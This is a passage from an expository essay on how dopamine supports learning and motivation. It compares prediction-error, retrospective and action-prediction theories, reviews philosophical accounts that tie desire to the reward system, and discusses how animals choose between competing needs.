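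The original temporal-difference theory doesn't predict this, because it holds that each pairing should move the tone's value by the same fraction of the error. Burke and colleagues found that the retrospective model fitted the mice's behaviour much better than a standard temporal-difference model, with Akaike scores of 347.2 and 445.5 respectively (lower is better). A temporal-difference model whose learning rate was adjusted to match the time between rewards came much closer, at 352.7. Burke and colleagues consider that adjustment ad hoc, since nothing in the theory explains why the rate should change with the time between rewards.

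Burke and colleagues also looked at what happened when the reward didn't come. By the equation, a tone with a value of 0.5 should produce an error of −0.5 if the reward is withheld, so dips in dopamine should appear about as early in training as responses to the tone. In six mice that got a reward on half the trials, the response to the tone appeared after 25 unrewarded trials on average, and the dip only after 107. They accept that a modified temporal-difference model could explain this delay if animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn exactly when.

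Defenders of forward prediction have their own test. Suppose reward follows a tone, and an experimenter adds extra rewards at other times. On the forward-prediction theory, unannounced extra rewards should make the tone matter less, because the animal is more likely to get a reward without it. If another cue announces the extra rewards, the tone should keep more of its influence, because rewards still come only after cues. On the retrospective theory, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the tone equally, because both make it less common for a tone to have come before a reward. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the response to the original cue more.

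That paper defends the retrospective theory by suggesting that animals treat the two cues as partly equivalent, which would protect the original cue when the other one signals the extra rewards. This is possible, but it would be more convincing if the difference disappeared when the cues were too dissimilar to be confused. The timing results also need confirmation from other laboratories, since several of the researchers who found them had proposed the retrospective theory.

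### Teaching an animal to repeat itself

All these theories are about learning what leads to what. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that seems to teach animals just to repeat what they have done. It occurs in the tail of the striatum, at the back of the structure, and resembles an action prediction error:

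action prediction error = 1 − predicted probability of the action taken

Suppose a mouse's brain gives a probability of 0.5 to going left after a high sound. If the mouse then goes left, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction rises to 0.6, so the error is only 0.4 if the mouse goes left the next time. The equation doesn't include the outcome, so the prediction would rise in the same way if going left brought no reward.

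Mice heard a mixture of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to choose the left or right port to get water. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and reward size did not significantly affect this response. The response shrank as the mice learned the task. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response, which would be expected if the new sound made the movement less predictable.

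Stimulating dopamine release in this area as the mice chose made them gradually more likely to choose the same side after hearing the sounds. Stimulating it when they found out whether they had been right did not. In a task where mice chose freely between the ports without sounds, stimulating the lower striatum made them favour a port, but stimulating the tail of the striatum did not. Mice also didn't seek out or avoid places where they received stimulation of the tail. These results are good evidence that dopamine can strengthen a response to a situation without making anything more valuable.

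In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer simulations, an agent that only repeated its past choices never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and went on doing so. An agent that also learned from reward did better than one that learned from reward alone, because it began to repeat its choices once they were mostly correct. Similarly, inactivating neurons in the tail of the striatum in the mice had little effect early in training, but consistently disrupted choices once a mouse was right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

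This could explain how an action that an animal starts for its outcome becomes a habit through repetition. Since the repetition system stores nothing about the outcome, making the outcome worthless wouldn't affect it directly, but Greenstreet and colleagues didn't test this. Dopamine in the same area also responds to threats, such as puffs of air, and they don't yet know how the two signals work together.

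### Speed and effort

Dopamine may also affect how vigorously an animal acts. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, Korbisch and Ahmed (2026) had people reach towards targets that gave a reward 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the time, and then bring their hand back. People reached faster, and no less accurately, towards targets that were more likely to give a reward. They learned whether they had won when they hit the target. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, so it was 0.67 for a win at the 33 per cent target and −0.67 for a loss at the 67 per cent target. People returned faster after more positive errors, and this difference in speed began 212 milliseconds after the feedback.

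Korbisch and Ahmed didn't measure dopamine, so their results show only that movement varies with the same quantities as the activity of dopamine neurons. Experiments that stimulate dopamine neurons or dopamine release in animals test its effects more directly, but their results are less consistent. In one experiment that Korbisch and Ahmed describe, stimulating dopamine neurons made resting animals more likely to start moving but didn't change how vigorously they then moved. Greenstreet and colleagues found that stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum affected neither the start of movement nor its vigor. They also cite experiments elsewhere in the striatum in which animals learned from stimulation at natural levels, but the stimulation didn't trigger movement or speed it up. Stronger stimulation might therefore produce effects on movement that dopamine doesn't normally have.

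Slower changes in dopamine are a better candidate for controlling vigour. Korbisch and Ahmed cite evidence that background dopamine levels track how often rewards have been arriving. It would make sense for an animal to use this to set its pace. An animal that can earn two rewards a minute loses one by wasting 30 seconds, but only a tenth of a reward if it can earn one every five minutes.

### What would separate the theories

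The theories make different predictions about what should happen when an experimenter changes one thing at a time:

| Theory | What dopamine does | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference error | Corrects the value of cues and actions | A surprise that leaves value unchanged produces no response and no learning |
| Errors about many features | Corrects predictions of flavour and other features as well as value | Such a surprise produces both |
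| Incentive salience | Gives cues their pull | Changing dopamine or the body's needs changes a cue's attraction before any new learning |
| Retrospective learning | Controls learning about what came before a reward | Learning per reward increases with the time between rewards |
| Action prediction error | Strengthens the response just made | The signal shrinks as the action becomes predictable, whatever it brings |

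More than one of these theories could be true, because dopamine neurons differ. Dudhabhate and Costa say that responses like the temporal-difference error are clearest in the mesolimbic pathway, so finding a different signal in the tail of the striatum doesn't refute the original theory. Dopamine could also contribute to both incentive salience and learning, since the same release could make a cue attractive now and change what the animal expects later. The retrospective theory competes more directly with the original theory because it explains the same mesolimbic signals differently.

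Many experiments have found prediction errors in dopamine activity, so the claim that dopamine signals them will probably hold up in some form. The evidence that dopamine broadcasts a single number to the whole brain is much weaker. If different dopamine neurons train different value functions, and others strengthen the tendency to repeat actions regardless of their value, then dopamine doesn't provide the single signal that the reward-signal account requires, even if some dopamine neurons do encode prediction errors.

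## Is a desire a state of the reward system?

Dopamine helps to train an animal's behaviour, so it may also help to explain what the animal wants. Some philosophers go further and hold that desiring something is the same thing as the brain's reward system treating it in a certain way. They present this as a scientific discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, and not as an account of what people mean by "desire".

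### The argument from natural kinds

People first knew water by what it does, such as filling rivers and quenching thirst. Chemists then found that a single substance does these things. Steam does neither, but it is still water because it is the same substance. Water is a natural kind, roughly a category that scientists find useful for explanation and prediction.

Pober describes how the same method applies to the mind. We start with the effects people associate with desire. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it and notices a tin of it in a friend's kitchen. We then look for whatever in the brain causes these effects. If a single structure causes them all, desires are states of that structure, even when the usual effects are missing. The search can also fail because one word covers different kinds of thing, as it did with jade, which turned out to be two different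 minerals. Paul Griffiths argued that "emotion" likewise covers at least two kinds of state, so scientists should stop treating it as one.

Fred Dretske linked desire to reward learning in 1988. He asked how beliefs and desires could explain a person's movements if nerve signals already do, and he answered by separating two kinds of cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, defines a triggering cause as an event that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes the triggering cause have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the reason the mouse moves the cursor instead of, say, changing the volume.

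After training, the sight of the lever makes the rat press it because earlier presses brought water, which strengthened the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. Dretske proposed that an animal's desires determine which outcomes can drive this kind of learning. The rat's desire for water therefore helps explain why the sight of the lever makes it press, even if the desire didn't trigger this particular press.

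According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder developed this idea into a complete theory of desire in 2004. He argued that a single structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, causes the actions, pleasure and some of the thoughts and attention that go with desire. Its output is a learning signal, so he concluded that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. *In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 2014) restates this as the view that to desire p is to constitute p as a reward. The view is about intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake.

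Pober recounts their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If the smile makes Juan's brain release a signal that strengthens the step, then the smile is a reward for him, and he desires it or something it signifies, such as her approval. He has this desire even when he is asleep, because it consists in how his reward system is organised. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb connected to a switch, since the bulb is there whether or not it is lit.

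The strength of a desire is how much it contributes to the overall learning signal, according to a passage quoted on the philosophy blog Atheist Ethicist (2018). On this theory, a person can have many desires that all contribute to one signal, which fits well with the reward-signal account. A desire can also keep the same strength while its effects vary. In the encyclopedia's example, a sleepy parent may do less for her child without caring about the child any less.

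Hunger is harder to fit in, because food becomes more rewarding when an animal is hungry. According to a review of Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his solution is that people desire food only as a means to something they desire for its own sake, which is keeping their blood sugar and other variables near the body's set points. The reviewer objects that a hungry child reaching for a bread roll surely wants more than this for its own sake. The objection seems right, because the set points may explain why the child wants the roll without being what the child wants.

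### A Radio Man who learns from radios

Quinn's Radio Man is disposed to turn on radios, though he doesn't enjoy it or see any point in it. According to the theory, this disposition isn't enough for desire. If a playing radio doesn't produce a learning signal in his brain, he doesn't desire it.

Pober imagines a modified Radio Man whose reward system responds to radios as other people's respond to what they desire, but who is otherwise like the original. The theory implies that this man desires to turn on radios. Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this, since they regard pleasure as only a common effect of desire. But Quinn objected that turning on radios made no sense from the man's own point of view, and adding an unconscious learning signal doesn't change that.

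The modified case may also be more realistic. If Radio Man gets better at fixing radios through trial and error, his successes presumably strengthen whatever he did just before them, so radios that are playing already work as rewards for him. On the theory, he would then lack a desire only if he never learned from success in this way.

### The argument from Parkinson's disease

Schroeder also used neuroscience to argue against cognitivism about desire, the view that to desire something is to judge it good. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 49* (2018) summarises the argument, which comes from a 2017 book chapter. In Schroeder's model, the cortex prepares several possible actions, and the brain holds them all back until input from the reward system helps to select one. A cognitivist has to explain where judgements of goodness enter this process.

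Judgements in the cortex might cause action without involving the reward system. But Schroeder thinks the result would be something like the tics of Tourette syndrome, which people don't experience as their own actions. Habits can also produce action with little help from the reward system, but they often conflict with judgement. For example, a driver may turn left at a familiar junction when he meant to turn right.

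Alternatively, the reward system itself might produce judgements of goodness. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and in its most extreme form it prevents people from acting. If the reward system produced these judgements, patients should find it harder to judge things good as the disease gets worse. Schroeder says that they don't report this difficulty.

As the blog's author objects, the argument is incomplete unless Parkinson's reduces what patients desire. A patient who can't get up to fetch a glass of water may still long for it. Le Heron, Morris and Manohar (2025), in *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens*, report that many people with the disease lose motivation, and that evidence links this loss to brain systems needed for goal-directed behaviour. So the disease seems to affect more than movement. But Schroeder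 can't simply treat lost motivation as lost desire, because on his theory motivation is only a common effect of desire.

A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point. Every desire may need the dopamine system to produce action, but some desires could still originate elsewhere, such as in judgements about what would be best. Similarly, every letter may have to pass through the post office, but people write them elsewhere.

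One of Schroeder's two arguments that don't depend on patients is that the reward system lacks the connections to areas involved in memory and consciousness that would let people remember and report any judgements it made. This is some evidence against cognitivism, although judgements can presumably be unconscious.

Schroeder's other argument concerns pleasure. People often judge that they have a reason to do something because it will be pleasant, so the pleasure must explain the judgement. But he thinks things are pleasant because people desire them. If the desire were the judgement, the judgement would also have to explain the pleasure. A cognitivist could avoid this circle by denying that pleasure always depends on desire, which is plausible for simple pleasures such as a sweet taste.

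### Received reward or expected reward?

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but disagrees about which states. To calculate prediction errors, the system has to track both received and expected reward. Pober identifies desires with states that track expected reward, rather than received reward as Arpaly and Schroeder do.

He illustrates the difference with two characters. Marge has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the idea, but she tries them to avoid offending her host and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it turns out to be far too sweet. With made-up numbers for the rewards, the two theories give opposite answers about what they wanted before they ate:

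| | Expected | Received | Prediction error | Desire before eating, for Arpaly and Schroeder | Desire before eating, for Pober |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge and the frog legs | 0 | 4 | +4 | Yes | No |
| Homer and the Milky Way | 4 | 0 | −4 | No | Yes |

Pober's answers are much more natural. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge had always desired food that tastes like chicken but didn't know that frog legs do, and that Homer desired a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar still had it. Pober accepts that this is consistent, but we wouldn't ordinarily attribute these desires to Marge and Homer.

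Pober's main argument is that when a monkey reaches for juice, its desire has to be active before it gets the juice. Expected reward rises as soon as a light signals that juice is available, whereas received reward changes only when the juice arrives. So only expected reward can cause the reach. Pober adds that a lasting desire and its active form must belong to the same part of the system, since the active form is just the lasting desire when activated. On his theory, having a lasting desire for juice means having a reward system that is set to respond to signs of juice.

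Arpaly and Schroeder could use Dretske's distinction to reply that the desire is the structuring cause of the reach, which doesn't have to be active at the time of the action. Expected reward may trigger the reach, but the monkey expects reward from the light only because the juice it drank before was rewarding. This is a reasonable defence in the monkey's case, but it doesn't help with Marge. Her capacity to enjoy frog legs hadn't shaped her behaviour at all before dinner, so there is little reason to call it a desire.

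Arpaly and Schroeder had considered the expected side and rejected it, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that a desire can have the same content as a prediction, because direction of fit concerns only what a person should do with the state. In Pober's theory, Homer's reward system predicts only that a Milky Way would be rewarding, so Homer can want one without expecting to get it.

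The prediction is not an ordinary belief either. Someone might be convinced that she would enjoy the opera while her reward system predicts no reward from it, and on Pober's theory she wouldn't yet desire to go. His theory also implies that a person doesn't desire a reward until some cue has come to predict it. This is the right result for Marge, but it seems to imply that a newborn doesn't desire milk until it has learned a sign that milk is coming.

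### Addiction and blame

Which side is right matters when we judge people with addictions. The review of *In Praise of Desire* considers a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. Most people would blame this parent, but probably not quite as much as one who did the same to watch a football match. This is a problem for Arpaly and Schroeder, because they think blame depends on a person's intrinsic desires, and someone with an addiction seems to want the drug far more than they want to do right.

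Addictive drugs are unusual because they act on the dopamine signal directly. When a food brings a reward of 2, the expected reward settles at 2 and learning stops. Suppose a drug also brings a reward of 2, but its effect on dopamine keeps the prediction error at 1 or more however high the expectation gets. With a learning rate of 0.2, each dose raises the expectation by at least 0.2, so 20 doses after reaching 2 it will be at least 6.

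Arpaly and Schroeder use this gap to partly excuse the parent. In the example, the reward received has a strength of 2, so on their view the desire does too. The other 4 units of motivation come from a faulty prediction, which isn't part of the desire and so doesn't reflect badly on the parent. But if Pober is right, the prediction is the desire, and its strength is 6. He concludes that this excuse fails, though he thinks there are probably others.

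The reviewer isn't convinced by the excuse for addicts, even on Arpaly and Schroeder's own terms. Arpaly and Schroeder say that habit drives much addictive behaviour. The reviewer objects that making people aware of a tic is the best way to stop it, but being aware of an addiction doesn't weaken it much. Arpaly and Schroeder also say that cravings are out of proportion to the addict's real desire, to which the reviewer replies that a craving may just be what a very strong, unsatisfied desire feels like.

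Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, reject the assumption behind this dispute, that drugs distort a prediction. They argue that drugs create desires directly, without changing what the person expects to enjoy. One reason they give is that people who have been through withdrawal are more likely to take a drug again than people who have never used it are to start, even though they know from experience what withdrawal is like. They also describe an experiment by Cindy Wyvell in which rats with artificially raised dopamine worked much harder than other rats for sugar while they heard a sound associated with it, but no harder when there was no sound. If the dopamine worked by making the rats expect to enjoy sugar more, it is hard to see why that expectation would rise only while the sound played.

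This evidence counts more clearly against conscious predictions than against the kind Pober has in mind, since he agrees that the reward system's predictions aren't beliefs. A raised prediction that lasts only as long as a sound may be hard to distinguish from a raised desire. Pober acknowledges that he is translating Berridge's findings into a framework Berridge doesn't accept.

Holton and Berridge also offer a better basis for the excuse, which is that addictive desires are very hard to resist, but usually not impossible. Smokers can wait until a flight is over, and pilots who will lose their jobs if they fail a drug test are remarkably good at quitting. If so, the parent in the car is partly excused because resisting was difficult, whether or not the desire was fully the parent's own. The reviewer similarly suggests that the desire for cocaine may have overwhelmed the parent's self-control,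 whereas a desire to watch football could hardly have been that strong, so the football fan's self-control must have been weak.

### Pleasure instead of learning

Pleasure-based theories start from the same everyday facts but treat pleasure as the essence of desire. Carolyn Morillo, using much the same method as Schroeder, argued that pleasure is the reward system's release of dopamine, and that this release combines with beliefs to cause action. Since pleasure does what desires do, she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

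The evidence is now against her first step. Berridge and Robinson's dopamine-depleted rats still felt pleasure, and Holton and Berridge report that people with Parkinson's disease rate the taste of sugar normally. Schroeder avoids this problem by treating the dopamine signal as one normal cause of pleasure, not as pleasure itself. But he also thinks pleasure represents the world satisfying a person's desires better than they expected. The review of his 2004 book points out that people also enjoy things they fully expect. A morning coffee that is exactly as good as usual is still pleasant, even though the prediction error is 0.

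Galen Strawson connected desire with being pleased when something comes about. Smithies presents a counterexample in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. Charlotte wants to watch a rare sport again, but she is attracted by the uncertainty about whether she ever will, and she would lose interest if she came to believe either that she would or that she wouldn't. She therefore has the desire without any tendency to be pleased on learning that it will come true. Smithies proposes instead that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when one *imagines* it, a condition that Charlotte meets.

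The proposal explains how people can usually tell what they want. A person can find out whether she wants another glass of wine by imagining having one and noticing how she feels. The proposal also implies that neither version of Radio Man desires a playing radio, because neither takes any pleasure in the thought of one. On Smithies's theory, this is why they have no reason to turn radios on.

However, Smithies has to accept that people often act without desire. In an example from Fred Feldman, Bob has to take a long walk in the hot sun to buy beer. If Bob takes no pleasure in the thought of the walk, even as a way to get beer, Smithies says that Bob doesn't want to take it. That matches how people often talk. But the theory also implies that an addict who takes no pleasure in the thought of a drug doesn't desire it, however hard they work to get it, which would surprise most people who have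 had a craving.

The theory also separates desire almost completely from goals. Smithies allows that the pleasure might have no effect on behaviour, and that an animal unable to imagine alternatives has no desires. Such an animal could still pursue an outcome and adjust its actions to reach it. Imagined pleasure is therefore unlikely to be what makes a state a goal, even if Smithies is right about the ordinary concept of desire.

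Carruthers's *Pleasure and Desire* gives pleasure a larger role in action. When a person considers an option, the brain's valuation networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of how the person represents the option, and a desire is a representation that includes pleasure. The pleasure carries information about adaptive value, which is roughly how much something helps an organism survive and reproduce, so a desire can be mistaken. Carruthers thinks that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut signals the arrival of sugar or fat, so his theory doesn't require people to notice it.

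He also says that desires include an automatic urge to move, which leads to action unless the person holds it back. This might account for addicts who expect no pleasure from a drug, if the urge can remain after the pleasure has gone. But then the urge would explain what the theory mainly uses pleasure to explain.

### A learner that can't move or feel

The reward theory implies that something could have desires without being able to move or feel. The encyclopedia's example is an organism that desires sunny days but doesn't enjoy them, isn't disappointed by clouds and would do nothing to bring about sunshine. To have this desire, it only has to represent sunny days and learn from them in the right way. Defenders can reply that this seems absurd only because we are used to the common effects of desire, just as steam might not seem like water to someone who had only seen rivers.

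The comparison with water is weaker than it looks, because reward learning normally makes an action more likely, and it isn't clear what an organism that never acts would learn. Perhaps it would come to think about sunny days more often. Even if we called this a desire, it wouldn't be a goal because, like a longing for pi to be rational, it couldn't direct any action.

The 2004 book's reviewer also thinks Schroeder confuses two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person gets for earning or deserving it, but the technical sense doesn't require this. According to the reviewer, Schroeder reasons that learning theory explains what rewards are, that to be rewarded is to be given what one desires, and that learning theory therefore explains desire. The conclusion doesn't follow if "reward" changes meaning between the premises. The objection is fair, but it doesn't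 affect the argument from natural kinds, which requires only that a single brain system cause the effects of desire.

Whether such a system exists is a question for neuroscience, and the evidence has become less favourable. Pober notes that researchers dispute what the dopamine circuits compute, but considers the prediction-error model safe. That seems too confident, because the retrospective theory of learning explains many of the same dopamine signals differently. His theory might survive even if the retrospective theory is right, because animals would still work out how likely a reward is after a cue, and he doesn't commit to where in the brain this happens.

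The claim that one system causes all the effects of desire is harder to defend. Dopamine seems to have several functions, and pleasure doesn't seem to depend on it. If action, pleasure and attention turn out to have partly separate causes, "desire" may be a single name for several kinds of state, as "jade" is for two different minerals. Philosophers could still call a state a desire if it had enough of the usual effects, as holistic theories of desire already do, but driving reward learning would then be only one of those effects.

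## How do competing motives settle on one action?

An animal usually has several motives at once but only one body to act with. Aristotle asked whether someone equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and water, would be stuck between them. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey and called the puzzle Buridan's ass. Real animals don't starve in this position, so something must break the tie. Something must also keep them from switching after every mouthful, since an animal that keeps running between food and water gets little of either.

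### Hungry and thirsty mice

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) put mice in the donkey's position. They restricted each mouse's food and water, held its head still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. One spout gave water and the other gave liquid food, salted so that it wouldn't quench thirst. Every few seconds the mouse smelled one of two odours. One odour, used on two-thirds of trials, meant that both rewards were available, and the other meant that neither was. When both were available, the mouse received a drop of whichever it licked first. The mice made hundreds of choices in a session, until they wanted no more of either reward.

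Across 22 sessions with 15 mice, the animals chose the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When their needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time.

This pattern rules out three simple strategies. If a mouse satisfied one need completely before turning to the other, it would switch only once. If it always chose what it needed more, it would stay with one reward until its needs were equal and then alternate at regular intervals, because food and water take time to reduce hunger and thirst. If it chose between the rewards at random with equal probability, its bouts would average only two choices.

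The lengths of the real bouts fitted a process with a fixed chance of 0.061 of ending after each choice. The average bout is then about 16 choices (1 ÷ 0.061), but about half end within 11 choices and 4 per cent last for more than 50. In such a process, a mouse that has taken fifteen drinks in a row is no more likely to switch than one that has taken two. The amount of food a mouse ate in one bout also didn't predict how much it drank in the next, so salt in the food probably didn't cause the switches.

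It is harder to say how much the mice's needs influenced their choices. Richman and colleagues measured a mouse's thirst at each moment by how many more drops of water it would take before the session ended, and its hunger in the same way. They combined these into a score:

relative need = (thirst − hunger) ÷ (thirst + hunger)

The chance of choosing water rose with this score, but that was almost inevitable because the score is calculated from the choices a mouse has yet to make. Suppose a mouse will take 60 more drops of water and 20 of food. Leaving out a scaling step, its relative need is (60 − 20) ÷ (60 + 20) = 0.5, and 75 per cent of its remaining choices will be for water, whatever causes them. If those choices came in random order, the chance of choosing water would rise by 0.5 for each point of relative need. The observed figure was 0.43. Because the score already includes information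 about future choices, it is more impressive that the previous choice predicted the next one better than the score did.

There is better evidence that needs affect the choice. Mice short of only food or only water mostly chose what they lacked. Richman and colleagues also used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time, in two mice that had eaten and drunk their fill and two that were only hungry. The full mice sometimes began to drink, and the hungry ones sometimes switched from food to water, but at other times the stimulation had no visible effect. When the mice started choosing water, they continued for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

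### A state that drifts between goals

In seven mice, the researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once, in regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. In the second before each odour, when the mouse couldn't know which odour was coming or when, about 20 per cent of the neurons already carried information about its next choice. These neurons were widespread, though the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information than the cortex. Small movements of the mouse also predicted its choice, but less accurately than the neurons did.

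This activity seems to have been more than a memory of the last reward. It became a poor predictor of the mouse's choice just before a switch, when a simple memory should have been as clear as at any other time.

Richman and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the brain's goal state is like a ball on an uneven surface. The surface has a well for food, a well for water and a third for everything else the mouse might do. At each moment:

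change in position = pull of the slope + random noise

When the odour arrives, the mouse chooses the reward whose zone the ball is in. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well, so the water well gradually gets shallower as the mouse drinks. Needs therefore affect the choice indirectly, by changing how long the ball tends to stay in each zone. This also answers Aristotle's question, because the donkey is usually leaning towards one option before anyone offers it a choice. If its state is exactly between the wells, noise will push it one way or the other.

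The model also predicts that a mouse should be more likely to switch after a longer wait, because the ball has more time to cross. When the wells are equally deep:

chance of having switched = ½ × (1 − e^(−2kt))

Here t is the time since the last choice and k is the rate of crossing. If k is 0.006 per second, the chance of switching is about 6 per cent after 10 seconds, 11 per cent after 20 and 26 per cent after a minute. After a very long wait it approaches 50 per cent, as if the mouse had never chosen before. The real mice did switch more after longer waits, but they matched the predicted curve only moderately (R² = 0.41).

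The researchers set the model's three adjustable numbers using behaviour alone, and the model then reproduced the loss of predictive activity before switches. They also tested a rival model in which the noise was too weak to cause switches, and occasional strong pushes from elsewhere caused them instead. The recordings fitted the drifting-state model better, but this doesn't rule out every outside influence. The researchers acknowledge that if the pushes were themselves noisy, the rival model would need more of them and would be harder to distinguish from their own.

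In a final test, the researchers activated the thirst neurons of two mice before giving them access to the spouts. Activity only sometimes shifted towards the pattern that later preceded choices of water, and the shift faded slowly afterwards. The thirst neurons could therefore change the goal state while the mouse had nothing to drink. The model's close fit to the stimulation experiments is weaker evidence for the model, because the researchers multiplied the pull of the slope by 3.3 to get it. They report that the original value gave a similar pattern.

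### Two units that inhibit each other

The landscape describes how the state moves without specifying the wiring that moves it. One simple circuit that could do so has a unit for each behaviour. Each unit excites itself and inhibits its rival:

new activity = input + 0.6 × own activity − 0.6 × rival's activity

Activity can't fall below 0. Suppose thirst gives the drinking unit an input of 5, hunger gives the eating unit an input of 4, and both units start at 0:

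| Step | Drinking | Eating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 7.18 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 8.22 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 9.46 | 0 |

The drinking unit's small advantage in input has shut off the eating unit, so the animal drinks without also making weak attempts to eat. The drinking unit's activity continues to rise until it levels off at 12.5.

The circuit also explains persistence. As the animal drinks, the input from thirst falls. When it reaches 3, the drinking unit settles at 7.5 and sends the eating unit 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 units of inhibition. This exceeds the input of 4 from hunger, so the animal keeps drinking even though hunger is now the stronger input. It switches to eating only when the input from thirst falls below about 2.67. Without this persistence, it would switch as soon as thirst fell below hunger, and switch back after a bite or two. Redgrave, Prescott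 and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, call this switching back and forth "dithering" and describe positive feedback as an effective cure.

If both inputs are exactly 4, both units stay at 4 forever, stuck like the donkey. But a difference of 0.01 between the units grows by a fifth at each step and silences one of them after 37 steps, so a slightly noisy brain won't remain stuck. The circuit also needs noise to reproduce the mice's irregular bouts. Without it, the timing of switches would depend entirely on how quickly drinking reduces thirst, and the bouts would be far more regular than those observed. With enough noise, the circuit tends to stay in one of two states, much like the two wells, and sometimes jumps to the other.

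### Selection by the basal ganglia

When behaviours inhibit each other directly, the number of connections grows quickly as behaviours are added. Redgrave and colleagues point out that each of n behaviours needs a connection to every other, which makes n(n − 1) connections. A central switch needs only one connection from each behaviour and one back to it, or 2n. Ten behaviours would therefore need 90 connections with direct inhibition and 20 with a switch. Adding an eleventh would take 20 more with direct inhibition and two more with a switch. A central switch is also easier to improve without disturbing the systems that control each behaviour.

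Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, act as a switch that selects between competing actions. The basal ganglia receive a signal of each available action's salience, meaning how urgent the action is given the animal's needs and surroundings.

Humphries and Gurney, in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, explain how a computer model from 2001 makes the choice. The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly, at about 60 spikes a second in primates, and hold back the actions they connect to. An action goes ahead when its own output neurons fall quiet. The striatum inhibits the output neurons of each action in proportion to that action's salience, while another structure, the subthalamic nucleus, excites the output neurons of all the actions at once. A simplified version is:

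output = 2 + 0.3 × total salience − the action's own salience

As before, activity can't go below 0. The table shows what happens when a thirsty mouse notices a cat:

| Action | Salience before | Output before | Salience after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Eat | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Flee | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Drinking is as urgent as before, but the alarm raises the total salience enough to block drinking while releasing flight. With many strong competitors, the shared excitation could become so great that it blocked every action. In the full model, a feedback loop between the subthalamic nucleus and the neighbouring globus pallidus prevents this by damping the excitation.

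The theory explains why stimulating the basal ganglia can evoke movement at once, although damage to them doesn't abolish movement. The evidence that the basal ganglia choose between competing needs is less direct. Richman and colleagues found information about the next choice in parts of the striatum, but no region that seemed to control the switches. They sampled only a small fraction of the brain, so they may have missed such a region. The basal ganglia could instead carry out a choice that a wider network has already made.

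### Competition between movements

A mouse that has settled on water must still select a movement, and possible movements may compete at this stage too. Redgrave and colleagues describe selection as a hierarchy in which the brain chooses a general course of action, then an action that serves it, then a pattern of muscle activity. The affordance competition hypothesis, associated with Paul Cisek, describes a less sequential process. *Task-Relevant Information Modulates Primary Motor Cortex Activity Before Movement Onset* (Calderon, Van Opstal and colleagues, 2018) explains that, under this hypothesis, the brain prepares several possible actions in parallel, and information about the task biases the competition between them, even in the area that sends commands to the muscles.

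The main evidence comes from monkeys. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* summarises an experiment in which Cisek and colleagues showed monkeys two possible targets for a reach. Activity in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, reflected the positions of both. When a cue then revealed the correct target, the signal for that direction grew and the other shrank. The paper also cites a different interpretation, which Dekleva and colleagues offered in 2018. A monkey may have only one plan on each trial, sometimes for one target and sometimes for the other, which would look like two plans after researchers averaged the trials.

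*Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that when people had to choose between two targets, they took longer to start reaching and were better at stopping the reach than when there was only one. Both results make sense if rival plans weaken each other, because a weaker plan takes longer to trigger a movement and is easier to cancel. But the delay alone could just mean that choosing takes time.

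### Food, mates, rivals and danger

Some of the best evidence on how drives other than hunger and thirst interact comes from fruit flies. Jiang and Pan (2022), in *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors*, review work on the pC1 neurons, a small group of brain cells that promote both courtship and fighting. When researchers activated some of these neurons in males with fewer than 20 pulses of light per second, the flies fought but didn't court. With more than 30 pulses per second, they courted while the light was on and fought after it went off. Jiang and Pan suggest that the systems for courtship and fighting inhibit each other, so that fighting emerges when courtship stops.

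The effects can last much longer than the stimulation. Males that met about ten minutes after it ended still fought intensely. Devineni and Scaplen (2022), in *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, explain that the stimulated neurons don't stay active for that long, but cells further along the pathway do. The neurons that sustain a motive may therefore differ from those that start it.

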